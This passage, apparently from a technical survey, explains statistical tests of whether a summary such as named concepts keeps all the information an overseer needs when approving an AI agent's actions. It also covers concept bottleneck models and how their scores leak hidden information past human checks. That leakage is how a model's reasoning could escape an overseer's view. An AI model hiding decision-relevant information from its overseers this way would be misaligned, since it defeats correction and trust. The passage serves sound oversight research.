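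The products are positive on average if transcripts that look more dangerous than predicted from their summaries also lead to harm more often than predicted. The false-alarm rate is approximately correct in large samples if the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n, so each regression can be fairly inaccurate. With x = H and T = (D, B), the products have a mean of 0.025 and a variance of 0.0231, and a one-sided test needs about 230 cases for 80% power.

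The measure depends only on an average, so opposite effects can cancel. If a pattern made harm more likely in half the cases and less likely by the same amount in the other half, G would stay near zero even if the summary showed which half each case was in. Shah and Peters also give a version for many features, which takes the largest G and raises the threshold to allow for the number of comparisons. An overseer could use it to check thousands of a language model's activations against a list of named facts. It would still miss a parity, where no single fact is informative.

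*Kernel tests* can detect more kinds of patterns. A kernel is a formula for how similar two cases are. One kernel test computes the similarity of every pair of cases, once by input and once by outcome, and removes whatever T can predict from both. It rejects if cases that are still similar in their inputs also tend to be similar in their outcomes. Shah and Peters note that its guarantee is weaker. For any one distribution, the false-alarm rate approaches 5% as the data grow, but no sample size is large enough for all distributions.

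### Testing the number of directions

When the summary consists of a few weighted sums of the input, the test checks how many are enough. Sliced inverse regression gives each of the p directions an eigenvalue that measures how far the slice averages spread out along it. *Asymptotic and bootstrap tests for subspace dimension* (Nordhausen, Oja and Tyler, 2016) states the null hypothesis that m directions account for all the differences between the slices, so the other p − m eigenvalues are zero in the population. In a sample, those eigenvalues are slightly above zero by chance.

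The usual statistic is n times the sum of the p − m smallest eigenvalues. *itdr* (2022), which describes a software package for this kind of reduction, uses the same form for a related method. If the inputs are normally distributed and there are H slices, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with (p − m)(H − m − 1) degrees of freedom. Suppose there are ten inputs, ten slices and 500 cases, and one direction is enough. The other nine eigenvalues add up to about 0.14 on average, and a test at the 5% level rejects only if their sum is above 0.19.

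The procedure for finding the number of directions starts with m = 0 and adds one until the test does not reject m. It goes back to Li's 1991 paper, and *Deciding the dimension of effective dimension reduction space* (2010) follows it. For small samples, Nordhausen and colleagues replace the chi-squared distribution with one computed from artificial datasets that resemble the real data but satisfy the null hypothesis.

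A rejection shows that the slice averages differ in more than m directions. The outcome may still depend on only m or fewer, because an irrelevant input can also shift the averages when the linearity condition fails. The test can also miss a direction that matters, however many cases there are. For Y = X₁², sliced inverse regression finds nothing, so the procedure stops at m = 0, as if no direction mattered. A yes-or-no outcome gives only two slices, so the formula has zero degrees of freedom for m = 1 and there is no test for a second direction.

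The chi-squared approximation can also be poor. In *Model-Agnostic and Uncertainty-Aware Dimensionality Reduction in Supervised Learning*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran simulations of 100 cases with ten inputs, where one direction was enough. In every run, a chi-squared test wrongly rejected one direction as insufficient. The weighted chi-squared test, which uses a more careful approximation, did so in 3.4% of runs.

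### Comparing two predictors

A more direct method is to check whether the full input X improves predictions beyond the summary T. In this *added-value test*, we train one predictor on T and another on both T and X, then compare their losses on held-out cases. The null hypothesis is that the best predictor from T has the same expected loss as the best predictor from T and X. The test works for transcripts, images or activations, and it doesn't need a formula for the distribution of the data.

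The comparison tests whether T is predictively sufficient when it uses log loss, and whether T is decision-sufficient for an overseer with that c when it uses the approval loss.

The obvious test, which divides the difference in loss between the two predictors by its standard error, is unreliable when T is sufficient and both predictors are good. Their predictions are then almost identical, so the difference in loss is close to zero in every case, and so is its standard error. The ratio depends on small chance differences in training, and its distribution is unknown.

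Yu and colleagues avoid this by testing the two predictors on partly different cases. They divide the data into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and rotate until each part has been the test set. Within each test set, they test both predictors on the same two thirds of the cases and each predictor alone on a further sixth. The separate cases add ordinary random variation, so the average difference follows a normal distribution that the test can use. Splitting the cases this way reduces the test's power somewhat. The predictors must also approach the best possible ones quickly enough as the data grow.

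The new test was developed to choose the number of directions, but the comparison is the same for any summary. In a simulation with 200 cases where two directions mattered, the new test rejected a single direction in 96% of runs, compared with 52% for the weighted chi-squared test. It rejected the correct number, two, in 6.8% of runs, slightly more than the intended 5%. In another simulation, five hidden factors affected both the outcome and 1,000 inputs. The new test always rejected fewer than five factors and rejected five in 5–6% of runs. When the factors had only weak effects on the inputs, an older test that ignored the outcome rejected too small a number in less than a third of runs.

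The test adds directions one by one, so they must first be ranked by importance. A neural network's first layer doesn't provide this ranking, since many different sets of weighted sums contain the same information. *FlowSDR* (2026), which presents a neural method of reduction, identifies only one theoretically grounded procedure for choosing the number of sums in such networks. That procedure compares errors on held-out data and adds a penalty.

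A rejection can be a false alarm if the predictor trained on T is too simple. For example, if the probability of harm is highest at middle values of T, a straight-line predictor will do badly with T alone but may improve when X contains the square of T, even though T is sufficient. A non-rejection can mean that the predictor trained on everything missed a useful pattern. Training a probe to recover the right decision from the summary also doesn't settle whether the summary loses anything. Sevetlidis notes that a successful probe shows only that this kind of probe can recover the variable on this sample. A probe that is right 99% of the time may still be wrong in the most harmful cases.

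### From lost information to regret

A test may correctly reject a summary that still keeps everything the overseer's decision needs. At c = 0.2, enough data would show that (D, B) is not predictively sufficient, but an overseer who decides from it has zero regret.

*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) makes this objection to tests like the one for doctors' expertise. The paper proposes measuring *boundary regret*, the expected loss from keeping the model's original decision after learning what a human expert thinks. Boundary regret is positive only if the expert's opinion can move the probabilities far enough to make another action better. On average, it equals the value of consulting the expert before deciding.

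Shah and colleagues tried this on 500 chest X-rays, with a neural network and five radiologists who each judged five conditions, giving 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. For each image, the majority view of the other four radiologists served as the truth. The radiologists added a lot of information, lowering the log loss by 0.387 nats on average. The researchers then changed only the rewards, which set how probable a condition had to be before treatment was the better choice.

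| Treat if the probability is above | Correlation between information added and boundary regret | Combinations with any boundary regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.477 | 25 of 25 |
| 1/6 | −0.051 | 25 of 25 |
| 5/6 | −0.112 | 7 of 25 |

With the threshold at 5/6, the estimated regret was zero for 97% of the images on which the radiologist and the network disagreed most. The network rarely gave probabilities near 5/6, so the radiologist's opinion hardly ever changed the best decision.

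These figures come from predicted probabilities, which can be wrong. Shah and colleagues simulated cases with no boundary regret, then shifted the probabilities calculated with the expert's opinion by one unit of log-odds, for example from 0.50 to 0.73. This made 23% or 40% of the cases appear to have boundary regret, depending on the direction of the shift. Using actual losses instead avoids this problem but requires more labelled cases.

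We can work out how many for the approval example at c = 0.4. One overseer reads (D, B), and another reads the whole transcript. For each past case, we subtract the second overseer's loss from the first's. The overseers act differently only on deletions with no backup and no pattern H, where the first refuses and the second approves.

| Case | Share of all cases | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|
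| Both act alike | 0.8750 | 0 |
| Only the reader of the transcript approves, no harm follows | 0.0875 | 0.4 |
| Only the reader of the transcript approves, harm follows | 0.0375 | −0.6 |

The mean difference is the regret:

0.0875 · 0.4 − 0.0375 · 0.6 = 0.0125

The variance is

0.0875 · 0.4² + 0.0375 · 0.6² − 0.0125² = 0.0273

The null hypothesis is that the regret is zero. A one-sided test at the 5% level rejects it when the average difference is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero. For 80% power, the true mean must lie another 0.842 standard errors above that threshold. The number of labelled cases is therefore

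n = (1.645 + 0.842)² · 0.0273 / 0.0125² ≈ 1,080

With 200 cases, the power would be 28%, so the test would usually miss the regret. By the same method, about 570 cases are enough to detect the difference in log loss between ideal forecasts from (D, B) and from the full transcript. But the log loss test would reject just as often at c = 0.2, where the regret is zero. Yu and colleagues' split would raise the number of cases needed from 1,080 to about 1,600.

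Only about 135 of the 1,080 cases need labels. These are the cases in which the two overseers disagree; when they act alike, the difference is zero whatever the outcome. The overseer who reads (D, B) refused the action in every disagreement. If that overseer was in charge, the action was never run, so someone has to run it on a copy of the system to find out whether it would have caused harm.

### Showing that the regret is small enough

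The usual null hypothesis favours the summary, because a test with too little data will probably find no regret. We can reverse this by choosing the largest regret we would tolerate and making the null hypothesis that the true regret is at least that large. Only the last step of the test changes. We calculate the average difference in loss, add 1.645 standard errors, and accept the summary only if the result is below the tolerable regret. If the true regret is at least the tolerable amount, the risk of accepting the summary is about 5%. With too little data, the summary will now usually fail.

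The number of cases needed depends on the gap between the true regret and the limit. For (D, B) at c = 0.4, the true regret is 0.0125. Showing with 80% power that it is below 0.025 takes 1,080 cases again, because the gap is also 0.0125. A limit of 0.05 takes about 120 cases, and a limit of 0.015 takes about 27,000. The overseer should set the limit before looking at the data, based on the summary's benefits, such as reading time saved or mistakes that developers can catch.

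When two overseers almost always agree, this kind of test may need no labels. At c = 0.2, the overseer who reads (D, B) and the one who reads the transcript always act alike. If they agree in 200 randomly chosen cases, we can be 95% confident that they disagree in fewer than 1.5% of all cases. A disagreement can add at most 0.8 to the expected loss, so the regret is below 0.0125.

All these figures depend on which overseer reads the full input. If the second overseer is a network that never learned to recognise H, the measured regret of (D, B) will be zero at any c. Someone choosing between the summary and that network may not need to know more, but this result doesn't show that the summary is sufficient.

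### Checking every possible input

Sometimes an average isn't enough, and the overseer wants to be certain that leaving out a given entry would never worsen the decision, whatever the input. This can be very hard to establish, even with a complete formula for how good each action is for each input. *The Optimizer Quotient and the Certification Trilemma* (Simas, 2026) proves that the problem is coNP-complete in the static case, where each decision stands alone and the input fully determines the score of every action. An algorithm that is fast in every instance therefore exists only if P = NP.

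As with the statistical tests, it is easier to show that a set of entries is insufficient than that it is sufficient. Two inputs that agree on the entries but have different best actions are enough to prove it insufficient. In the approval example at c = 0.4, these could be two deletions without a backup, one with the pattern H and one without. Showing that a set is sufficient requires ruling out every such pair, and fifty yes-or-no facts allow more than 10¹⁵ different inputs. The problem is just as hard with only two actions and a single entry to leave out. Accepting actions slightly worse than the best doesn't make it easier in general, because in the hard instances every wrong action is much worse. A checking program must therefore sometimes be slow, give no answer or be wrong.

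Several kinds of structure make the check fast:

- The possible inputs are few enough to list, as with the eight combinations of D, B and H.
- The formula shows that an entry adds the same amount to the score of every action, so it can't affect which one is best.
- The entries interact only in small groups that overlap in a tree-like pattern, so a program can check each group and combine the results.
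- The entries are interchangeable. If only the number of true facts matters, twenty facts give 21 different cases instead of more than a million.

Someone has to know the structure is there, and Simas's running times don't include the work of finding it in an arbitrary formula. If some combinations of entries can never occur, finding the shortest sufficient list gets even harder, because different entries can then replace each other.

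Random sampling avoids this difficulty because it bounds only the average regret. The 200 agreeing cases give the same guarantee whether there are eight possible inputs or 10¹⁵, but they would probably miss an input that occurs once in 10,000 cases.

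## Concept bottleneck models and the information their concepts leak

The tests in the last section check a summary that already exists. *Concept bottleneck models*, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, are neural networks that produce a summary by estimating values for a list of named concepts, then predict the outcome from those values alone. Koh's team tried the design on photographs of birds and X-rays of knees. The list is meant to account for every prediction, but the values often carry other information too, so a prediction can depend on facts that none of the named concepts describe.

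### Filling in the list and correcting it

The network has two parts. The *concept encoder* g reads the input and gives each concept a score ĉ, usually an estimated probability that the concept is true. The *label predictor* f reads only these scores and predicts the outcome:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

In the approval example, the encoder would read the transcript and score D ("deletes data") and B ("a backup exists"), and the label predictor would turn the two scores into a probability of harm. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring What Matters* that some newer systems have the same structure. In these systems, a language model answers fixed questions, for example about an agent's next action, and a rule turns the answers into a decision.

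Training requires past cases with known concept values as well as known outcomes. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, set out the three methods that Koh's team described:

- *Independent training* teaches the encoder to predict the true concept values and, separately, teaches the label predictor to predict the outcome from the true values.
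- *Sequential training* trains the encoder first, then trains the label predictor on the encoder's scores.
- *Joint training* trains both parts together to minimise λ · (concept loss) + (task loss). The weight λ determines how much the concepts matter, and at λ = 0 the model is an ordinary opaque network.

A person who finds a wrong concept score can correct it, and the label predictor then makes a new prediction. Such corrections can make the model more accurate than an opaque one. Skirzyński's team trained models to sort small pictures of invented robots into two types, which depend on body parts such as antennae, head shape and knees. An opaque network was right 88% of the time, and a concept bottleneck model with seven relevant concepts was right 84.5% of the time, partly because its scores for knees were no better than guesses. With perfect corrections, the concept model reached 92.0%.

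Corrections have to be right where the bottleneck model is wrong. A simulated expert and a language model each got about 80% of the concepts right. The expert's corrections produced 42% of the gain from perfect corrections, but the language model's produced only 11%, because its answers about the knees were also guesses.

### The assumption that the list is complete

A prediction from the true concept values can match a prediction from the full input only if the concepts are complete, meaning I(Y; X | C) = 0. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) note that completeness is an implicit assumption of concept bottleneck models. The assumption is false in the approval example because D and B leave out H.

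Some tasks have a complete list of concepts by definition. A Sudoku board is valid if each of its nine rows, nine columns and nine blocks contains every digit once, which gives 27 yes-or-no concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues let models pass uncertain boards to a person but aimed for 99% accuracy on the rest. The concept bottleneck model could judge 80% of the boards, while an opaque network could judge only 3%, probably because the network had to learn the whole rule at once. The long list also made the concept bottleneck model sensitive to small errors. When the images were blurrier, the accuracy of its concept predictions fell from 97.5% to 92.3%, but the share of boards with at least one wrong prediction rose from 25% to 59%, and the model could judge only 59% of the boards.

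The most popular test of concept bottleneck models uses photographs of 200 bird species. Skirzyński's team found it in 72 of 123 papers on these models. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) explains that the usual version gives each species its own profile of 112 attributes. The true concepts therefore determine the species, so a good result on this test is weak evidence about tasks whose concept lists leave out information the decision needs.

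The fixed profiles also let an encoder recognise the species first and then infer its attributes from the species. In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) tested this with artificial pictures in which one attribute of a bird had been changed. The models detected the new attribute only 28–34% of the time, which is worse than chance, although most of them got about 96% of the concepts right on ordinary photographs. This suggests that the models had memorised whole species profiles.

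### How a score can carry a second fact

Suppose a jointly trained model for the approval example scores D at 0.83 for deletions without the unnamed pattern H, 0.87 for deletions with it, and almost 0 for all other actions. Its scores for B are close to 0 or 1. Every score is correct when rounded to yes or no, but the label predictor can also use the second decimal place. For a deletion without a backup, it predicts a 0.30 chance of harm if the score for D is 0.83 and a 0.70 chance if it is 0.87.

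At c = 0.4 this model has zero regret, while an overseer who knows only the true values of D and B has a regret of 0.0125. The named concepts are therefore not sufficient. The model's score for "deletes data" contains one bit about deletion and a second bit about H. This is *leakage*, information in a model's concept values beyond what the named concepts contain. Someone who compared the model with an opaque network would find no loss of accuracy and might wrongly conclude that deletions and backups are all that matter.

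Leakage can also make corrections backfire. Suppose the model is about to approve an action with a "deletes data" score of 0.83 and no backup, and an overseer confirms that the action does delete data. Overseers commonly enter a confirmed "yes" by setting the score to either 1 or the 95th percentile of past scores, which here is 0.87. At 0.87 the model forecasts a 0.70 chance of harm and refuses the action, so the overseer has reversed the decision by confirming an entry that was already correct.

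Joint training favors the hidden bit because it lowers the forecast loss far more than it raises the concept loss. Compared with a score of 0.85 for every deletion, the scores of 0.83 and 0.87 raise the average concept loss by 0.00014 nats. They lower the average log loss of the forecast by 0.0206 nats, about 150 times as much. Leakage therefore lowers the joint loss unless λ is above about 150.

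Parisini's team found a clear case of leakage in pictures of simple 3D shapes. They trained two models that differed only in λ, and both got nearly every concept and label right. They then replaced all the scores with the true concept values. The model with λ = 0.1 did as well as a label predictor trained on the true values, but the model with λ = 0.01 did 67 percentage points worse because it had relied on differences between scores that rounded to the same answer.

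### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage by comparing the information in a score with the information in the concept's true value. *Concept-task leakage* (CTL) is the extra information about the outcome:

CTLᵢ = max( 0, [ I(ĉᵢ; Y) − I(cᵢ; Y) ] / Ent(Y) )

Ent(Y) is the entropy of Y, the total uncertainty about the outcome, and is 0.634 bits in the approval example. The true value of D contains 0.123 bits of information about harm and the leaky score contains 0.140, so the CTL of D is (0.140 − 0.123) / 0.634 = 0.027. The CTL of B is zero, and the model's average is 0.014.

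*Inter-concept leakage* (ICL) is the extra information that two scores contain about each other:

ICLᵢⱼ = max( 0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(Ent(ĉᵢ) · Ent(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(Ent(cᵢ) · Ent(cⱼ)) )

It would be positive if the score for "deletes data" were higher whenever there was no backup. On eight datasets, models with more leakage of either kind tended to do worse after corrections. Correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 for CTL and from 0.41 to 0.86 for ICL.

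Makonnen and colleagues measure leakage across all the concepts together as I(Y; ĉ | C), the information that the scores add about the outcome once the true values are known. They estimate it with a version of the added-value test, which compares classifiers trained on the true values with and without the scores. In artificial data with known amounts of leakage, the estimates usually rose and fell with the true amount, but a few were negative, which is impossible for the real quantity.

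In the approval example this measure is 0.0297 bits, exactly the information that D and B leave out. It cannot be larger, because X is the encoder's only input. If the concepts are complete, the measure is zero, but CTL can still be positive because the score for one concept may carry information about another. CTL can also miss a leaked fact that matters only in combination with others, as in a parity, because it measures one concept at a time.

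Skirzyński and colleagues computed CTL and ICL for four kinds of model on the robot task, in one training run each:

| Model | How it represents a concept | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck model | One score | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | A mix of two lists of numbers, one for "present" and one for "absent" | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic model | A probability distribution over lists of numbers | 0.108 | 0.041 |
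| Energy-based model | A score from a network that also predicts the label directly from the image | 0.002 | 0.000 |

A CTL of 0.10 means that the average concept carries extra information equal to 10% of the uncertainty about the label. Representations with more capacity leaked more. The energy-based model has almost no leakage, but only because its predictions don't use the concepts until someone corrects one. A low CTL therefore doesn't guarantee that the concepts explain the prediction.

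These measures also don't show whether the label predictor uses the extra information. Skirzyński's team tested this by rounding a model's own scores to yes or no and entering the results as if they were corrections. This leaves each concept's yes-or-no value unchanged, so any loss of accuracy comes from the information that rounding removes. The standard model lost no accuracy, so its label predictor had not relied on the leaked information. The concept embedding and probabilistic models each lost about 18 percentage points of accuracy on the robots whose entries the researchers replaced.

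Models relied on leakage more consistently when another AI model had chosen their concepts or labelled their training pictures. All four kinds of model then lost accuracy in this test, and true values helped about as little as the models' own answers. The same problem appeared with photographs of 25 bird species, though in only one training run. A model with automatically labelled concepts named the right species 84.8% of the time, but only 44.5% of the time after the researchers corrected every concept. With the same corrections, the accuracy of a model trained on people's labels rose from 39.6% to 70.6%. Someone who compared the two models only before the corrections would have chosen the one with the misleading concept list.

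### Yes-or-no concepts

The simplest remedy is to pass on only a yes or no for each concept. Researchers call these *hard* concepts, as opposed to *soft* scores. Rounding removes the hidden bit by turning both 0.83 and 0.87 into "yes".

Hard concepts can still leak information if the model learns to record some of them incorrectly. Suppose a jointly trained model falsely records a backup whenever a deletion has no backup and lacks the pattern H. The entries "deletes data, no backup" then appear only when the probability of harm is 0.70. At c = 0.4, an overseer who refuses exactly those actions has zero regret, although the form contains only two yes-or-no facts. Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier work that found such leakage with hard concepts, though less than with soft ones. Independent training removes the incentive for these errors because the label predictor learns from the true concept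 values instead of the encoder's output. This kind of leakage is also easier to detect, since the backup entry in this example is wrong in an eighth of all cases.

Alshami and colleagues compared three models with hard concepts, three with soft ones and an opaque network on three sets of photographs. The table gives the share of images that the models classified correctly.

| Photographs | Concepts | Hard concepts | Soft concepts | Opaque network |
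|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 112 attributes for 200 species | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| PartImageNet | 40 object parts for 158 classes | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |
| Pascal-Part | Four object parts for every class | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |

The hard models leaked almost nothing on any of the three sets. On the birds, where the concept list is complete, they did as well as the opaque network. On PartImageNet, even a classifier trained on the true concept values was right only about 12% of the time. The soft models got 98–99% of the concepts right and named the object correctly more than 70% of the time, so most of their success must have come from leakage. Alshami and colleagues suggest that high concept accuracy limits leakage, but the limit was not very tight here.

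The gap on Pascal-Part has more than one cause. The hard models all used the same list of concepts and predicted 96–97% of them correctly, but their task accuracy ranged from 52% to 70%. The list must therefore support at least 70% accuracy, and the weaker models lost some accuracy in training. An overseer who measured only the gap between a hard model and an opaque network could blame the concepts for problems that a better label predictor would fix.

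### The minimal concept bottleneck

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to a gap in the training objective. Ordinary training requires each score to contain its concept, but nothing requires it to contain only that. Their *minimal concept bottleneck model* adds this requirement. It represents concept j by a number zⱼ, to which it adds random noise, and training maximises

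log q(y | z) + β · Σ log q(cⱼ | zⱼ) − γ · Σ KL( p(zⱼ | x) ‖ q(zⱼ | cⱼ) )

with both sums over the concepts.

- The term log q(y | z) rewards good predictions of the outcome from all the numbers together.
- The term with β rewards numbers from which the concept is easy to read. An ordinary concept bottleneck model has only this term and the reward for predicting the outcome.
- The term with γ penalises any difference between the distribution of zⱼ given the full input and its distribution given only the concept's true value. It reaches zero when the rest of the input no longer affects zⱼ.

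For a yes-or-no concept, the target is 3 for "yes" and −3 for "no", the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the penalty is half the squared distance between the encoder's output and the target. If an encoder encoded a hidden bit by outputting 2.8 or 3.2, the penalty would be only 0.02, but after the noise a reader could tell the two apart just 58% of the time. The noise makes small differences nearly useless, and the penalty discourages large ones.

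Almudévar and colleagues measured leakage by leaving some properties of the images off the concept list and checking how much of the uncertainty about those properties the model's numbers removed, beyond what the concepts explained.

| Images | Leakage: ordinary model | Leakage: minimal, high γ | Accuracy: ordinary model | Accuracy: minimal, low γ | Accuracy: minimal, high γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
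| Objects on a robot arm | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 92.7% | 24.9% |
| Simple 3D shapes | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100% | 100% | 30.1% |
| Everyday objects and animals | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 72.4% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 78.3% | 73.5% |
| Animals | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 90.6% | 88.7% |

Concept accuracy barely changed, falling from 96.3% to 95.8% on the birds. Task accuracy fell sharply on the robot arm and the 3D shapes because the task was to recognise an object's shape, and the concept lists covered other properties, such as colour. Models with hard concepts did no better, at 24% and 30%. The ordinary model's scores for those other properties had also carried information about shape, which hid the gap in the lists. Almudévar and colleagues therefore don't regard the lower accuracy as a defect.

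However, their leakage measure can miss the leakage that matters most. With low γ, measured leakage on the 3D shapes fell to 2.5%, but accuracy stayed at 100%, far above what the concepts allow. The measure covered the colours of the floor and walls but not shape, so it missed the information about shape that leaked.

The method may also be hard to apply reliably. When Alshami's team trained a minimal model on the birds, it got only 72% of the concepts right. On PartImageNet it classified 72% of the images correctly, six times the accuracy the true concepts allow, so it was still leaking a lot of information. A different γ or other training choices may explain the discrepancy.

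### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga thinks that the effort to eliminate leakage is a mistake. His argument has five steps:

1. A model restricted to its named concepts can match an opaque network only if those concepts are complete.
2. Real lists are usually incomplete. Labels are expensive, nobody knows in advance which concepts a task will need, and models with automatically chosen concepts still trail opaque networks.
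3. A large loss of accuracy makes a model impractical, and user studies suggest that people value accuracy above interpretability.
4. The label predictor therefore needs some information from the input that the concepts do not contain.
5. This information can leave correction by hand intact, if the model keeps it apart from the part of the representation that a correction overwrites.

He calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions. The extra information R must supply everything relevant that the concepts lack, so that I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C), and each concept's own information must stay in the part that people can overwrite. In the approval example, a benign model would have clean entries for D and B and a separate number for H. Correcting the backup entry would then change the forecast as it should and leave H unchanged.

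To train such models, Espinosa Zarlenga adds the task loss computed with every concept set to its true value. Once the concepts are right, the model can reduce this loss further only by learning what they leave out. He proves that, under standard assumptions, minimising the added loss maximises I(Y; R | C). He has no such proof that the model won't also encode the concepts elsewhere, but he expects it not to, because networks tend to learn simple solutions and using the corrected value is simpler than encoding the same concept again.

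He tested the idea on the birds with only 22 of the 112 attributes. A model with these concepts and 500 unnamed numbers identified the species 73.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model without the extra numbers. Both predicted the concepts about equally well, and corrections improved both. Corrections hardly changed the accuracy of several leaky models trained without the added loss. The results were similar on four other sets of concepts and images, but the extra information had to be stored where corrections would not overwrite it. With 9 of 85 animal attributes, models that stored it in the concept scores became less accurate as people overwrote those scores.

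The results support the claim that leakage and correction are compatible, but they don't answer the main objection, that someone who reads the concepts can no longer see what the decision is based on. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts. If the model detects signs of spread and uses them, a doctor can check every concept without finding the reason for the recommendation.

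In the approval example at c = 0.4, two developers could each propose a deletion without a backup. A benign model would give both proposals the same correct entries but approve one and refuse the other because of H. The developer whose proposal was refused would have no incorrect entry to dispute.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model with an incomplete list can fully explain its predictions, whether or not it leaks. That is true of the outcome, since D and B don't explain why some of these deletions cause harm and others don't. But D and B do fully explain the decision of an overseer who uses only those two entries and refuses both actions. The developers can argue that this policy is too cautious, and at c = 0.4 that argument would have some merit.

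He also argues that his leaky model uses the concepts much as the strict one does. For each species, he listed the five inputs with the largest weights in each model's label predictor. On average the two lists shared 4.3 inputs, almost as many as the lists of two strict models from different random starts. But 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones. The leaky model was right about 26 percentage points more often, and since the two models predicted the concepts about equally well, the difference probably comes from the unnamed numbers.

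With a separate place for the unnamed information, the overseer could at least see when that information matters. Almudévar and colleagues suggest adding one to their own model as future work. At c = 0.4, the number for H would change the decision only for deletions that have no backup and no pattern. These are an eighth of all cases, and someone could read their transcripts in full. If H is hidden in the score for "deletes data", nobody can pick out these cases.

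### When a concept is missing

The argument for leakage also assumes that the extra information makes up for a missing concept in new cases. Skirzyński and colleagues tested this with the robots' feet. A robot's type depends on whether its feet are pointed or flat, but each kind comes in five shapes. The training pictures contained only six of the ten shapes, and the list had a separate entry for each of those six. For the 40% of test robots with other feet, all six entries were correctly "no", so the list didn't show whether the feet were pointed or flat.

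With every concept corrected, the standard model was right on 92% of the robots with familiar feet and 77% of the others. The concept embedding, probabilistic and energy-based models could all pass on more information from the image, but even with perfect corrections, none beat the opaque network's 88%.

The three models failed for different reasons. The concept embedding model recorded whether unfamiliar feet were pointed, and a probe trained on robots with such feet could read this with 99% accuracy. But the model recorded it differently for familiar feet, so probes trained only on those were right between 30% and 90% of the time, depending on the training run, and the model's own label predictor had the same difficulty. When the probabilistic model's encoder couldn't recognise a concept, corrections replaced information from the image with numbers that were nearly the same for "present"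 and "absent". The energy-based model was 8 percentage points more accurate before corrections when it didn't have to learn the incomplete concepts.

Replacing the list's six entries for particular foot shapes with a single entry for pointed feet solved most of the problem. The corrected standard model then gave the right answer for 91% of the robots with unfamiliar feet.

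## How much of the signal named features capture in real tasks

The robots' concept list had a gap because the experimenters had put one there. On real data nobody knows which concepts are missing, so researchers compare a named summary with an opaque model that reads the full input. If "no input" stands for the best guess someone could make without looking at the case, the result is a share:

share of signal captured = (summary − no input) / (opaque model − no input)

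Each term is a measure of performance on held-out cases, and the choice of measure matters a lot. One popular choice is the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful action gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counted as half. Blind guessing has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking has an AUC of 1. In the approval example, we can work out the share for (D, B) against an ideal reader of the transcript:

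| Measure | No input | (D, B) | Full transcript | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss at c = 0.2 | 0.160 | 0.085 | 0.085 | 100% |
| AUC | 0.500 | 0.853 | 0.877 | 94% |
| Information about harm, in bits | 0 | 0.196 | 0.226 | 87% |
| Expected loss at c = 0.4 | 0.160 | 0.135 | 0.1225 | 67% |

The same two facts capture between two thirds and all of the signal. Some overseers can suffer a substantial loss even when the AUC share is high, because the AUC averages over many comparisons that are irrelevant to their decision.

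### Knee X-rays with two targets

Two groups of researchers used X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American study of people with knee arthritis or a high risk of it. Koh's team predicted the *Kellgren–Lawrence grade*, the standard measure of severity, which radiologists assign from the X-ray. Their concept bottleneck model used ten named findings, such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the gap between the bones. Its typical error was about 0.42 of a grade, compared with 0.44 for a network without the bottleneck. A version with independent training, which does not reward the encoder for leaking information, also did about as well as the unrestricted network, so the named findings kept all the information about the grade that the network could use.

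The other group predicted knee pain, which patients had reported on a scale from 0 (worst) to 100 (none). The researchers developed a network on 25,049 observations and tested it on 11,320 observations from other patients. The grade explained 10% of the variation in pain and the network's score explained 16%, so the grade explained about 60% as much as the score did.

The grade did much worse at explaining why some groups of patients have more pain than others. Black patients' pain scores were on average 10.6 points worse than those of other patients. Among patients with the same grade, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for only 9% of it. Among patients with the same network score, the gap was 6.1 points, so the network accounted for 43%. By this measure, the grade captured only about a fifth of the signal that the network did. Overall accuracy alone would not have shown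 how much more the grade left out for these patients.

The researchers tried several other lists of findings, since a better one might have closed the gap. About a fifth of the observations came with a magnetic resonance image (MRI), from which radiologists had recorded damage to bone, cartilage and meniscus.

| Measure of severity | Observations | Variation in pain explained | Racial difference accounted for |
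|---|---|---|---|
| Standard grade | All | 10% | 9% |
| Narrowing of the joint space | All | 9% | 6% |
| Network's score from the X-ray | All | 16% | 43% |
| Named MRI findings | With MRI | 14% | 2% |
| Network's score from the X-ray | With MRI | 20% | 52% |

The network explained 20% of the variation using an X-ray, more than the named findings explained using an MRI, which is a much more detailed image. Adding the named X-ray findings to the MRI findings raised the variation they explained to 16%.

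The researchers also ran a form of added-value test. Nineteen named X-ray findings, including the grade, together explained 73% of the variation in the network's score. Among patients with the same findings, a one-point difference in the score still went with a 0.95-point difference in pain, compared with 0.94 points among patients in general. If the remaining 27% were noise, that link should have been much weaker, so the list was not sufficient for predicting pain. However, radiologists had recorded most of these findings only for patients who developed visible arthritis at some point, and the researchers entered zeros for everyone else. Some of the missing signal may therefore come from named findings that nobody recorded.

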